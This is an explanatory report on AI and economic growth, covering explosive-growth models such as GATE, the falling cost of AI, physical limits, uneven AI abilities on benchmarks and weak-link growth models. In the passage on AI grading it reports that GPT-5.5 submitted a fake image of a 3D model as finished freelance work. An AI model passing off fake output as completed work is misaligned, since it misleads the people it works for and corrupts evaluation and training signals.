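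Their reply on regulation relies partly on history. Britain banned the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers, but people smuggled both out from the 1780s to the 1840s. This is good evidence that a country can't easily keep a valuable technology to itself, but much weaker evidence about planning rules, which can delay every power station and factory even in a country enthusiastic about AI.

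### Adding the AI industry to the model

These arguments start from AI that can already do most work. Epoch AI's GATE model simulates how an economy might reach that point. Users choose inputs such as the computing power needed to automate every task, the returns to research on chips and software, and how well more of one task can make up for less of another. The model divides each year's output among consumption, ordinary capital, chips and research. More computing power automates more tasks, which raises output and pays for more computing power.

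In the technical paper *GATE* (2025), Erdil, Potlogea and colleagues assume that once automation takes off, every tenfold increase in computing power automates the same additional share of tasks. If automation takes off at a hundred-thousandth of the computing power needed for full automation, five tenfold increases remain, and each automates a fifth of the tasks that people were still doing at takeoff.

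According to Epoch AI's announcement of its *GATE* model (2025), growth during automation is 2 to 20 times the recent average of about 3%, and even under cautious settings the world has enough computing power to automate most tasks within two decades. The default settings produce growth of 23% in 2027, which Epoch AI calls extremely unlikely. Growth is lower if the model assumes that workers can't move to other tasks, investors are unsure how far automation will go, and AI companies capture only part of the value of their research. Under all three assumptions, the economy grows by 12% a year when AI can do 40% of tasks, and growth still becomes explosive near full automation.

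GATE's investment figures are a reason to distrust the model. Its optimal plan for 2025 was to spend $25 trillion on AI, about a quarter of world output and 50 times the $500 billion promised for OpenAI's Stargate project. Epoch AI thinks the gap may be partly because the world invests too little. GATE describes what an all-knowing planner would do, so real investors could reasonably spend less. But adding uncertainty and the research problem only reduces the share from 24% to 15% of world output, so the model probably leaves out something important that investors can see.

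GATE probably understates the physical limits on growth. It assumes that AI can replace people at every task without robots, and it doesn't explicitly model electricity supply. But it also leaves out technical progress outside AI, which would make growth faster.

In his review for Epoch AI, the economist Ben Golub praised GATE's treatment of chips and software but objected to its use of a single fixed number to describe how human and AI work combine. An AI system that starts out helping experienced staff might later supervise or replace them, which would change that number. Epoch AI recommends using GATE to understand how the parts of the economy interact, and does not treat its results as forecasts.

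### Cheap thinking and cheap goods

AI is becoming cheaper much faster than robots or buildings. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) reports that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or roughly 13-fold a year. Roodman tracked the cheapest way to reach particular scores on five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 model cost about 30 cents a question to score 75% on a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna scored about the same for 0.04 cents, a fall of more than 700-fold, according to *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (Tabarrok, 2026).

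Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, calculate that a $50,000 car would cost $296 after two years if its price fell as fast as AI's. Car prices won't fall that fast, because better AI can make a car cheaper to design without making its steel cheaper. A company can copy an AI model in moments at almost no cost, but a second robot needs as much metal and nearly as much factory time as the first. Better software also improves chips already in use but does little to improve a steel press.

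If computing cost $15,000 and a robot body cost $100,000, an AI worker with a robot body would cost $115,000. Making the computing 13 times cheaper would cut the total to about $101,000, a saving of only 12%. A second 13-fold fall would save about another 1%, because hardly any of the remaining cost would be computing.

Doing a job also involves costs that the price of a test answer leaves out. A builder who gets free answers to every engineering question still has to pour the concrete and wait for it to set. Cheap answers may reduce physical costs indirectly, for example by helping engineers design a $10,000 robot. Roodman's figures don't measure this indirect effect, which could matter far more than the direct saving.

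### How quickly factories could copy themselves

Computer chips are multiplying fast enough for explosive growth. Trammell and Korinek cite estimates that the total computing power of the world's Nvidia chips has doubled about every ten months for six years. With software as efficient as the human brain, the chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers. If computing power kept doubling at that pace, in about seven years there would be enough to run one for each of the world's roughly 3.6 billion workers.

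But a chip factory takes 1.6 to 2.2 years to go from the start of construction to production, according to the source that the technical paper on GATE uses. If new capital takes T years to build, the growth formula becomes

g = sA e^(−gT) − δ

because the factories that open today come from the savings of a smaller economy T years ago. With a wait of two years, growth of 3% falls only to 2.6%, but 15% falls to 11% and 30% falls to 19%. A third year spent waiting for permits or a grid connection would reduce the last figure to 16%.

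Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that investment delays would reduce growth only slightly in their model, but the model's formula gives a much larger reduction when all capital takes two years to build. They also point out that China has sustained growth of about 10% a year and once reached about 15%, so 30% would be only twice its best rate. But China was largely building things that richer countries already knew how to make, and AI would have to help the whole world grow twice as fast as China did in its best year.

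Chips also lose value quickly, at about 30% a year in GATE, partly because newer ones are so much better. If chips made up 40% of all capital and everything else wore out at 5% a year, average depreciation would be 15%. Growth in the third row of the first table would then fall from 15% to 5%.

A robot-run industry could avoid some of these limits by reinvesting everything it produced while people lived on the output of the rest of the economy. With a saving rate of 100% and A still at 0.4, the industry would grow by 35% a year, or 21% with a two-year wait. Machines would have to run the entire supply chain, including mines, power stations and the factories that make robot parts. Trammell and Korinek report little evidence of such an expansion in data up to 2025 on the supply chains for robots and computer equipment, citing work that one of them is still completing.

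If each unit of output needed as much land and energy as it does now, an economy growing 30% a year would run short of land before sunlight. Towns and other built-up areas cover about 1.5 million of the planet's 100 million square kilometres of habitable land, which leaves room for 16 years of such growth. Energy use would double every 2.6 years. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that the Earth receives about 1,000 times as much solar energy as people use, enough for 26 years of growth at that rate. Trammell and Korinek put the ratio above 5,000, enough for 32 years.

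Heat from computers is an even more distant problem. GATE caps computing at what the most efficient conventional chips that seem physically possible could do with 1% of the solar energy reaching the Earth. That would be enough to run about 800,000 simulated human brains for every living person.

These ceilings leave room for a decade or two of explosive growth, so the more immediate problem is how fast people can build power stations, transmission lines and mines. Trammell and Korinek think minerals are unlikely to limit growth permanently. The rare-earth metals used in electronics are widespread in the Earth's crust at low concentrations, and enough energy would make them extractable.

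They also acknowledge that energy and other resources are much harder to replace over short periods than over long ones. A factory with a fixed power supply can't double its output this year, but over 20 years it can switch to machines that use half as much electricity. Explosive growth would leave little time for such changes. The small share of income that natural resources earn today is therefore weak evidence that they would stay cheap in an economy that doubled every two or three years.

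## Why AI is strong at some tasks and weak at others

Most arguments for explosive growth start from AI that can replace people at nearly all work. The abilities of AI in late 2026 are much more uneven. In November it proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that mathematicians had failed to settle since 1859, and it has solved other famous open problems. But when *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six leading models that same month on everyday tasks from Epoch AI, none met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees.

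An AI system has uneven, or "jagged", capabilities if it is far above human level at some tasks and below it at others that seem similar or easier. Among people, one skill is a fairly good guide to another. Someone who can prove theorems about prime numbers, for example, can nearly always check a spreadsheet. This inference often fails for AI, so an employer can't judge how well a model will do a task from how hard people find it.

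### An experiment with consultants

The phrase "jagged technological frontier" comes from *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua et al., 2023), an experiment in which 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group completed realistic assignments. Some worked without AI, some had GPT-4 (the best model available at the time), and some had GPT-4 plus a short introduction to writing prompts.

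About half the consultants developed a new shoe for a neglected market in 18 steps, from brainstorming to writing a press release. Those with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more steps and worked 25.1% faster, and graders scored their answers about a third higher.

The other consultants had to tell a company which of its brands had the most potential. The right answer depended on details in interviews with company insiders, although the spreadsheet seemed to contain everything they needed. Without AI, 84.5% of consultants chose correctly, compared with 70.6% of those with GPT-4 and 60% of those with both GPT-4 and the introduction to prompting. The consultants with AI finished sooner, and their recommendations scored higher for coherence even though more of the recommendations were wrong.

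The researchers designed the brand task so that GPT-4 would struggle with it, so the experiment doesn't show how common such tasks are. It does show that skilled professionals working in their own field often failed to notice when the AI's output was wrong.

Dell'Acqua and colleagues were describing people who work with AI, but in 2024 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, used "jagged intelligence" to describe the models themselves, which could solve hard mathematical problems but get wrong whether 9.11 or 9.9 is larger. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) writes that the gaps are no longer about simple errors or hallucinations, which makes them harder to describe. He calls Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 "Jagged AGI", defining AGI as AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer. He notes that this leaves out physical work, dealing with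 people and most actual jobs.

### Scores on realistic work

The best-known measure of AI progress is the time horizon, developed by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR measures how long skilled people take to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. In METR's original March 2025 paper, the best models had a time horizon of about 50 minutes. A year later, Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). The 95% confidence interval for that estimate was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the tests contain few very long tasks.

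METR (2026) reports that time horizons doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months. A horizon grows about 3.3-fold a year at the slower rate and 8-fold at the faster one.

Success rates are lower on work that somebody needs done. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates how often coding agents complete research tasks for the company's staff without human help. In October, the agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that researchers may have changed what they delegate, so the rise doesn't measure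 improvement in the agents alone.

The success rates behind the averages vary widely by kind of task. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs for problems and 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users.

Agents that fail about half the time can still be very useful. The median researcher at OpenAI said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep using agents. Agent use by the 90th-percentile user came to $23,000 a day at list prices. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) also reports this figure.

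OpenAI's researchers can choose what to delegate to AI, but agents tested on the Remote Labor Index must attempt a fixed set of projects. The index consists of 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields, including architecture, video animation and data analysis, according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*. Human judges compare each AI result with what a paid professional delivered for the same brief. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* defines the headline figure as the share of projects in which the AI's work is at least as good. The best agent scored 2.5% when the index came out in October 2025. By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 16.1%, with Claude Opus 4.8 at 8.3% and GPT-5.5 at 6.3%, according to The Decoder.

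Better models explain only part of the jump. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026) reports that the new tests added a second agent, which inspected the work as a demanding client would and sent it back for repair. Fable 5 could also spend up to $150 a project, compared with $50 for the others. US export controls interrupted its run after 218 projects, but it would have scored 14.6% even if it had failed all the rest.

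The projects were worth about $600 each on average. If every attempt had used the full $150, each acceptable piece of work would have cost about $930, before paying anyone to pick out the good ones. Computing is getting cheaper so fast that the computing cost may soon be trivial, but somebody would still have to find the one delivery in six that was acceptable.

Other tests of professional work give very different scores. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* reports that Claude Sonnet 5.5 scores 75.5% on *APEX-Agents*, which covers tasks of several hours in investment banking, corporate law and consulting. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested models on Epoch AI's own work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the marking scheme. *“Unverifiable” tasks won’t stop AI progress* (Todd, 2026) reports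 that on a test of legal work created by the company Harvey, GPT-5.4 completed no tasks in March 2026, while GPT-6.2 completed about 16% in November.

| Test | Kind of work | Best score | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| APEX-Agents | Banking, law and consulting | 75.5% | September 2026 |
| Epoch Automation Reports | A research group's own tasks | 65% of the marking scheme | October 2026 |
| OpenAI, tasks of 2–4 hours | AI research | 46% completed without help | October 2026 |
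| OpenAI, tasks of 4–8 hours | AI research | 35% completed without help | October 2026 |
| Remote Labor Index | Freelance projects | 16.1% as good as a professional's | July 2026 |
| Harvey's legal test | Legal work | About 16% completed | November 2026 |

Much of the spread in AI's scores comes from how each test awards marks. A report that meets 19 of its 20 requirements earns 95% if each requirement carries equal marks, but the client will reject it if the error is in the total. Scores that count only finished work are therefore a better guide to how many jobs AI can take over, while scores that give partial credit are a better guide to how much time AI can save a person who completes the job.

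### Work that a computer can check

The most popular explanation for AI's uneven abilities is that AI improves fastest where a computer can check the result. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem many times, a program scores the attempts, and the training process makes the successful approaches more likely. A computer can check a formal proof or run code against a set of tests, so a model can practise on millions of problems without a person scoring its attempts. Nobody can score a new research direction that way, because its value may take years to show.

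METR's newest results fit this explanation. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added tasks that depend on judgement to METR's usual tests. In one, models had to design new evaluations of AI. METR's researchers did not consider any of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. In another, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did.

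An obvious remedy, having one AI grade another, can produce inflated scores. When the Center for AI Safety tried this on the Remote Labor Index, the AI graders scored GPT-5.5 almost three times as high as the human judges did. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted a fake image of a 3D model, which a judge could detect only by opening the model and inspecting its shape. A company that trained its models on such grades would partly be teaching them to produce work that looks finished, whether or not it is.

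Ease of checking can't fully explain which tasks AI does well. Engineers can measure whether code for running a model works and how fast it is, yet OpenAI's agents mostly fail at writing it. They do much better at watching training runs, where a good decision can be harder to define. Writing the code may be difficult because an agent has to understand so much of OpenAI's existing software before changing any of it.

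The amount of training data matters too. Programmers have published a lot of code, along with discussions of what went wrong and how they fixed it, but few architects publish every draft of a building with the client's objections. When answers can be checked automatically, a model can make up for a shortage of examples by generating its own through trial and error. AI should therefore be weakest where examples are rare and checking is slow, which is the case for much of the work that firms do for particular clients.

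### Long tasks and accumulated errors

Long tasks give a model more chances to go wrong. If a task has n steps, the model gets each one right with probability q, and one uncorrected error ruins the result, the chance of success is

P = qⁿ

A small gain in reliability on short tasks can greatly improve a model's success on long ones. A model that is 99% reliable at each step completes a 10-step task 90% of the time but a 100-step task only 37% of the time. At 99.9% reliability, it completes the 100-step task 90% of the time. The task length at which it succeeds half the time, its time horizon, is ln 2 / (−ln q), where q is its reliability at each step. That is 69 steps at 99% and 693 steps at 99.9%, so cutting errors by a factor of ten makes the time horizon about ten times longer.

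OpenAI's figures allow a rough test of this formula. Agents completed 46% of tasks lasting about three hours, so by the formula they should complete 0.46², or 21%, of tasks lasting six hours. They completed 35% of the longer tasks. The formula also implies an 80% success rate on tasks of about 50 minutes. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) analyses the same data, and its figures imply that agents reach 80% only on tasks of about 12 minutes.

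Short tasks therefore fail more often than the formula predicts, and long ones less often. One would expect this if an agent is good at some kinds of work and bad at others, whatever their length. (Researchers may also be pickier about which long tasks they delegate.) On the Remote Labor Index, too, the projects that took people longest were not reliably the hardest for AI. Errors do accumulate, but making agents more careful at each step would not help with tasks they fail for other reasons.

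### What a new colleague picks up

Much of what people need to know at work is not written down. An accountant may know that one customer always pays, but late, that the figures from the Leeds office need checking, and that the director reads only the first page. A model given the same request and files lacks this knowledge. The consultants' brand task was a milder case, because the crucial facts were in the interview notes.

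Employers can write down more of the context behind their work, and an agent with access to email and meeting transcripts can find some of it without help. For this reason, Hong and colleagues made gathering context part of the test at Epoch AI. But people often don't realise what they know until a newcomer makes a mistake.

A person new to a job learns from mistakes. Training changes the numerical weights inside a model, but ordinary use usually doesn't, so a model retains its experience in a job only through notes and stored conversations. These work well for facts and instructions, but less well for the sense of what matters that an employee develops over a year. A model that could learn from experience as efficiently as people do would overcome much of this weakness, and would also need fewer examples and less automatic checking.

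### Bodies

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec pointed out that computers could play draughts or take intelligence tests as well as an adult, but could not see and move as well as a one-year-old. He attributed this pattern, now known as Moravec's paradox, to evolution. Animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and natural selection has made people so good at both that they seem effortless. Abstract reasoning is recent and people are fairly bad at it, so it impresses them in a machine.

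The other causes also apply to physical skills, often more strongly. People have written down many of their thoughts but very little about how they move their fingers. A company can run thousands of copies of a model on a programming problem at once, but a robot has to practise in real time, and someone has to clean up after its mistakes. Simulation helps, but cloth, liquids and crowded cupboards are hard to simulate accurately.

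Factories avoid much of the difficulty by arranging the surroundings to suit the machine. A robot that welds car bodies works behind a fence, and each body arrives in the same position. A household robot has to work around whatever people leave on the floor. One rough estimate in early 2026 put Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon for making coffee in the real world at two minutes, when the best model's horizon on software tasks was about five hours. Part of the problem was vision, since models also had much shorter horizons on tasks that required them to read a computer screen visually.

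Newer models may do considerably better. *OpenAI's Agents Now Accelerate the Lab's Own Research* (Linford, 2026) reports that independent evaluators had given OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a robot arm by September 2026. A general-purpose model that can plan a physical job still needs good hands and fast reactions to carry it out, and progress in mathematics is weak evidence of progress in either.

### Will the weak abilities catch up?

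Todd argues that people confuse AI being worse at a task with AI improving slowly at it. In his view, AI is only "a couple of years behind" on work that is hard to check, and four more years of current trends would probably make it superhuman at much of it. He points to a set of more than a thousand arguments in philosophy, decision theory and AI safety that experts have scored for quality. If the trend since 2023 continues, models will match the experts' judgement in the first half of 2028. Todd also argues that tasks vary in how easy they are to check, so the usual training methods still work on vaguer tasks but take longer, and that skills learned on checkable tasks partly carry over to the rest.

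Several of the results above support him. The best score on the Remote Labor Index rose more than sixfold in about eight months. Newsroom America reports that models such as Opus 5.5 have moved from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" within a year on METR's task of designing evaluations, though METR's staff have not yet found a design they would use.

Naam sees a widening gap between tests and real work over the same period. He estimates that at 80% reliability, METR-style time horizons are 33 times as long as the same models' horizons inside OpenAI, and 41 times as long as at Google. From June to October, the horizon inside OpenAI grew far more slowly than extrapolations from tests predicted.

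Errors in METR's measurements are unlikely to explain a gap that large. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a serious mistake in the human completion times would change the horizons by a factor of about 2.3. However, Naam's test-based horizons are extrapolations from a general index of model scores. Some tasks researchers give agents may also be impossible. As agents improve, researchers probably give them harder work of the same length, which would make progress look slower than it is.

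A large gap could close quickly if the weak abilities are improving fast enough. Suppose a model's horizon is 40 times shorter on messy work than on tidy tests. The horizon on messy work would have to double about 5.3 times to reach today's level on the tests. That would take 21 months if it doubles every four months, about three years if it doubles every seven, and over six years if it doubles every fourteen. Todd and Naam could therefore have very different expectations for the 2030s even if they agreed on the size of the gap.

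Some doublings of the time horizon are also harder than others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 software tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were all about equally difficult for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. If messy work also has a range of task lengths that are about equally difficult, a year of rapid progress could be followed by a much slower one.

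Todd is probably right that AI's weak abilities are improving, since nearly all those measured have improved. His dates are much less certain, because his list includes only abilities that somebody has found a way to score. For example, one test of "research taste" asks models to design experiments that improve a result with as little computing as possible, which produces a score that companies can train models on. The abilities most likely to lag are those that nobody has found a way to score, and they are missing from his charts and everyone else's. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-check work to remain difficult to establish.

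Better measurements could still narrow the disagreement. OpenAI could keep a fixed sample of its researchers' assignments from March 2026 and run every new model on it, which would distinguish improvements in the agents from changes in what researchers delegate. It could also report the task length at which agents succeed 95% of the time, since an employer who wants to stop checking the work needs that figure more than the 50% one. The Center for AI Safety could publish the trend for each field in the Remote Labor Index, and robotics groups could test each generation of models on the same household jobs.

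If the slowest field kept pace with the fastest for two or three years, the case for lasting unevenness would be very weak. If the average kept rising while a few fields barely improved, Todd's forecast would be in doubt, and those few fields could matter more for total output than all the others.

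## How the tasks left to people limit total output

A few tasks that AI does badly can hold back an economy in which it does everything else well. Suppose a bakery makes wedding cakes, with one employee who bakes and another who decorates, each able to handle four cakes a day. If an oven that can bake a thousand cakes a day replaces the first employee, the decorator still limits how many the bakery can sell. The decorator can make some use of the extra cakes by throwing out the lopsided ones and spending less time hiding flaws under icing. That might raise sales from four cakes a day to five, but a second oven wouldn't raise them any further.

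Economists call decorating a weak link, an essential task whose slow improvement limits total output however well the firm does everything else. They also call this the "O-ring" idea, after the rubber seals on the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 after cold weather made the seals brittle. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) explains that the accident partly inspired the O-ring model of production that the economist Michael Kremer published in 1993.

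Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, has done the most to apply this idea to AI. He thinks AI will probably be the most transformative technology of the modern era, and that weak links will delay most of its benefits. Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that the harms could come sooner, because someone who uses AI to break a single link, such as the financial system, can do enormous damage.

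### How easily one task makes up for another

The usual formula for weak links is the CES production function, which stands for "constant elasticity of substitution". With two kinds of task, it is

Y = (aX₁^ρ + bX₂^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here Y is total output, X₁ and X₂ are the amounts of baking and decorating, and a and b reflect how much each matters. The elasticity of substitution is σ, which means that if baking becomes 1% cheaper relative to decorating, firms use about σ% more baking relative to decorating.

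If σ is zero, each decorating job needs exactly one cake and spare cakes are useless. If σ is above 1, enough baking can make up for any shortage of decorating. If σ is between zero and 1, both tasks are essential. The power ρ is negative in this case, so the baking term in the formula shrinks toward zero as baking becomes abundant, and output approaches a ceiling that depends only on decorating.

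For example, when σ is 0.5 and the two tasks matter equally, the formula becomes

Y = 1/(0.5/X₁ + 0.5/X₂)

With one unit of each task, output is 1. Ten times as much baking raises it to 1.82, a hundred times as much raises it to 1.98, and an infinite amount would raise it only to 2.

### What it is worth to do part of the work infinitely well

To work out this ceiling for a whole economy, one needs only σ and the share s of total spending that goes to the tasks AI takes over. In a competitive market, where firms pay for each task according to what the last unit of it adds to output, that share is

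s = a(X₁/Y)^ρ

Suppose AI then does those tasks infinitely well and nothing else changes. The first term in the production function vanishes, so the new level of output, Y′, satisfies

Y′^ρ = bX₂^ρ = (1 − s)Y^ρ

Dividing by Y^ρ and taking the root gives

Y′/Y = (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) uses this formula to calculate how much the economy would gain from unlimited software or unlimited cognitive work. Software makes up about 2% of US GDP. The paper assumes that cognitive work makes up a third of GDP, which is half of what workers earn. The table shows how large the economy would become in each case, with today's size set to 1.

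| Tasks that AI does infinitely well | Share of the economy | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 2% | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Cognitive work | 33% | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| Half of everything | 50% | 1.35 | 2 | 8 |
| Everything but the hardest 5% | 95% | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

Jones and Tonetti prefer a σ of 0.3. At that value, infinitely productive cognitive work makes the economy only 19% larger (they report 18%), compared with 50% larger at 0.5 and 238% larger at 0.75. A 19% gain spread over ten years would add about 1.8 percentage points to annual growth during that decade and nothing afterwards. Conversable Economist reports another calculation by Jones, in which AI replaces cognitive labour worth half of all economic inputs and GDP rises by 19%. The formula gives that result when σ is 0.2.

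The figure for software shows only the gain from doing today's software tasks infinitely well. People would use unlimited free software for much more, including bookkeeping, scheduling and other work that firms now pay people to do, so the row for cognitive work is a better guide to what very capable AI could add.

Even that row leaves out what people could produce after AI takes over their work, because the formula holds the amount of every other task fixed. If these people moved to the remaining tasks and were as productive there as the workers and equipment already in place, output would rise by a further factor of 1/(1 − s). With σ at 0.3, the gain from automating cognitive work would then be 78% rather than 19%. The actual gain is probably between those two figures, since an accountant can't become an electrician overnight and would need tools and a van.

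The same adjustment explains why Erdil and Besiroglu's hundredfold gain from automating 90% of tasks looks so much larger than the figures in the table. At a σ of 0.5, the formula gives a tenfold gain if nobody changes jobs and a hundredfold gain if everybody moves to the remaining tenth of tasks. Weak links can therefore leave room for enormous growth when AI takes over nearly all tasks, but they are much more restrictive when it takes over a third or a half of them.

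### Why steady automation gives steady growth

As machines get better at a task, that task matters less to further growth. In the bakery example with σ at 0.5, making baking ten times as abundant cuts its share of spending from 50% to 9%, because its price falls even faster than its quantity rises. The next tenfold improvement then adds only 9% to total output. Meanwhile, work whose productivity grows slowly, such as decorating cakes, cutting hair or looking after small children, rises in relative price and takes up a larger share of spending. Economists call this the Baumol effect, after William Baumol.

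This limit can benefit the people who do the remaining tasks. In a talk in May 2026, Jones gave the example of radiologists. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training them because machines would soon read scans better. There are now more radiologists than in 2016, and they earn more, because reading scans is only one of their tasks.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones (2019) worked out what the Baumol effect means for an economy that automates its tasks gradually. They concluded that growth depends less on what people are good at than on what is, in the words of a draft of the paper, "essential and yet hard to improve".

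In the simplest version of their model, machines and people never get better at any particular task, and all growth comes from handing more tasks to machines. This has two opposite effects. Firms have to spread their machines over more tasks, which leaves fewer machines for each, but they can concentrate their workers on fewer tasks. If machines do a fraction f of all tasks, concentrating the workers is equivalent to multiplying their number by

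(1/(1 − f))^(1/(1 − σ))

If σ is 0.3 and firms automate 1.4% of the remaining human tasks every year, the effective workforce grows by 1.4%/0.7, or 2% a year. If people save enough to keep the stock of machines growing at the same pace, output per person also grows by 2% a year. After about 165 years, people would do only a tenth of the tasks they started with, and growth would still be 2%.

In this model, growth speeds up only if the fraction of remaining tasks that firms automate rises each year, even as automation approaches 100%. That could explain why US output per person has kept growing at close to 2% a year through electrification, the combustion engine and the computer. Jones suggests that the economy may have needed all those inventions just to keep growth from slowing.

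Arjun Ramani and Zhengdong Wang were early and influential in applying this reasoning to modern AI, in their 2023 essay *Why Transformative Artificial Intelligence Is Really, Really Hard to Achieve*. They argued that AI would transform growth only if it could do the hardest essential tasks, and that progress on easier ones would mainly shift spending and workers towards the tasks it could not do. Their doubts that AI would soon overcome some of its technical problems have held up less well than this economic argument, which would still apply if AI could prove any theorem but could not do manual jobs such as fitting boilers.

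### How much past growth came from automation

Jones and Tonetti try to measure how important automation has been to US growth since 1950. They point out that replacing a worker with a machine adds almost nothing at first, because a firm makes the switch when the machine becomes just as cheap as the person. If a bakery worker and a kneading machine both cost $20 an hour, the bakery saves nothing on the first day. The gain comes later, because machines improve faster than people. If they improve 3.6% a year faster, the machine will do the same work for about $14 after ten years.

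They split the growth of TFP into two parts:

TFP growth = baseline growth + capital's share of income × (machine improvement − human improvement)

Baseline growth includes everything that would have happened if machines had improved no faster than people, such as people getting better at their tasks and firms using their resources more efficiently. For the private business sector from 1950 to 2023, they calculate that baseline growth was at most −0.1% a year and that machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. With both figures at those limits, the equation is

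1.2% ≈ −0.1% + 0.35 × 3.6%

so on these estimates all the productivity growth came from machines getting better at the tasks they had taken over.

To get these numbers, Jones and Tonetti needed to know what fraction of tasks machines did in each decade. No statistical agency records this, so they asked ChatGPT. For the car industry, for example, it listed 100 essential tasks that existed in both 1950 and the present, such as engine assembly and fitting windscreens, then estimated how far firms had automated each one at ten-year intervals. For private business as a whole, the automated share rose from about a third in 1950 to 81% in 2023. People therefore do only 19% of tasks but still earn 58% of the income, as one would expect from the Baumol effect.

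Jones and Tonetti then imagine that firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 while machines kept improving at the old ones. At least 87% of the productivity growth since then would have disappeared. Machines would have done the same third of the work more and more cheaply, and capital's share of income would have been almost zero by 2023, compared with the actual 42%. If σ is 0.1 instead of 0.3, the loss would be at least 57%.

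| Sector | Year automation stops | Productivity growth lost, at least |
|---|---|---|
| Private business | 1950 | 87% |
| Agriculture | 1950 | 28% |
| Motor vehicles | 1987 | 57% |
| Retail trade | 1987 | 50% |
| Software | 1987 | 50% |
| Computers | 1987 | 20% |

The result depends heavily on ChatGPT's estimates, which imply that firms automated 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year. With σ at 0.3, concentrating workers on fewer tasks would then have raised their effective number by about 2.4% a year, slightly more than the 2.3% in the data. That leaves no growth to attribute to people getting better at their jobs. If the true rate of automation was half as high, baseline growth could have been as high as 1.1% a year and the gap between machine and human improvement as small as 0.1 percentage points, in which case the calculation would no longer show that automation mattered much.

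Jones and Tonetti themselves describe the measurement as "heroic", and in their January draft they called the use of ChatGPT the key "weak link" in their results. They plan to repeat the exercise many times to estimate its margin of error. This will show whether ChatGPT gives consistent answers, but it could be consistently wrong about how much of a 1957 car factory ran without people. A much better test would be for historians to check a random sample of the tasks against trade journals and factory records.

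They also assume that firms tend to automate the tasks with the highest labour costs first. They defend this by citing Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks people do slowly and expensively are often easy for machines.

### Two simulated futures

In the second half of the paper, Jones and Tonetti use the same model to simulate the future. New ideas improve machines, better machines take over more tasks, and the extra output pays for more research. This feedback speeds growth up, while the remaining human tasks hold it back. Jones and Tonetti assume that people get only 0.5% better at those tasks each year, a figure they chose by introspection. They reason that a graduate today is probably only a little better than a graduate in 1950 at writing essays or inverting matrices without a computer.

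In one simulation, the historical pattern continues and machines improve 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. In the March 2026 version, growth in income per person rises from 2% to only 2.5% by 2075. Income in 2060 is 13% higher than it would have been without the acceleration.

In this simulation, Jones and Tonetti consider three cases. If firms can automate every task, growth eventually explodes. If 3% of tasks always need people, growth eventually falls towards 0.5% a year, the rate at which people improve. In the intermediate case, the human share of tasks keeps shrinking but never reaches zero. Growth follows nearly the same path in all three for the first 75 years, until about the end of the century, because people are still doing many tasks that machines will take over later.

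The other simulation makes machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth is above 6% by 2030 and close to 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite around 2060 unless some essential task always needs people. (As with Roodman's curve, the infinity means only that the model stops working.)

This faster simulation starts in 2020 with growth of 4.2% a year, about twice the usual rate, but actual growth has not been close to that since. So if the whole economy comes to behave like the computer industry, the explosion would probably come later than 2060 in this model. Jones and Tonetti regard the two simulations as extremes and expect something in between.

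The numbers have changed a good deal between drafts. In the January version, machines improved at least 5 percentage points a year faster than people, and output was 19% higher in 2060. Balsinde (2026), in *Past Automation and Future AI*, summarises a talk the two economists gave in February, when even full automation took about two centuries to produce infinite income. The simulation based on the computer industry appeared in March, and its growth rate reached 13% by May, when Jones presented it as "Moore's Law Everywhere".

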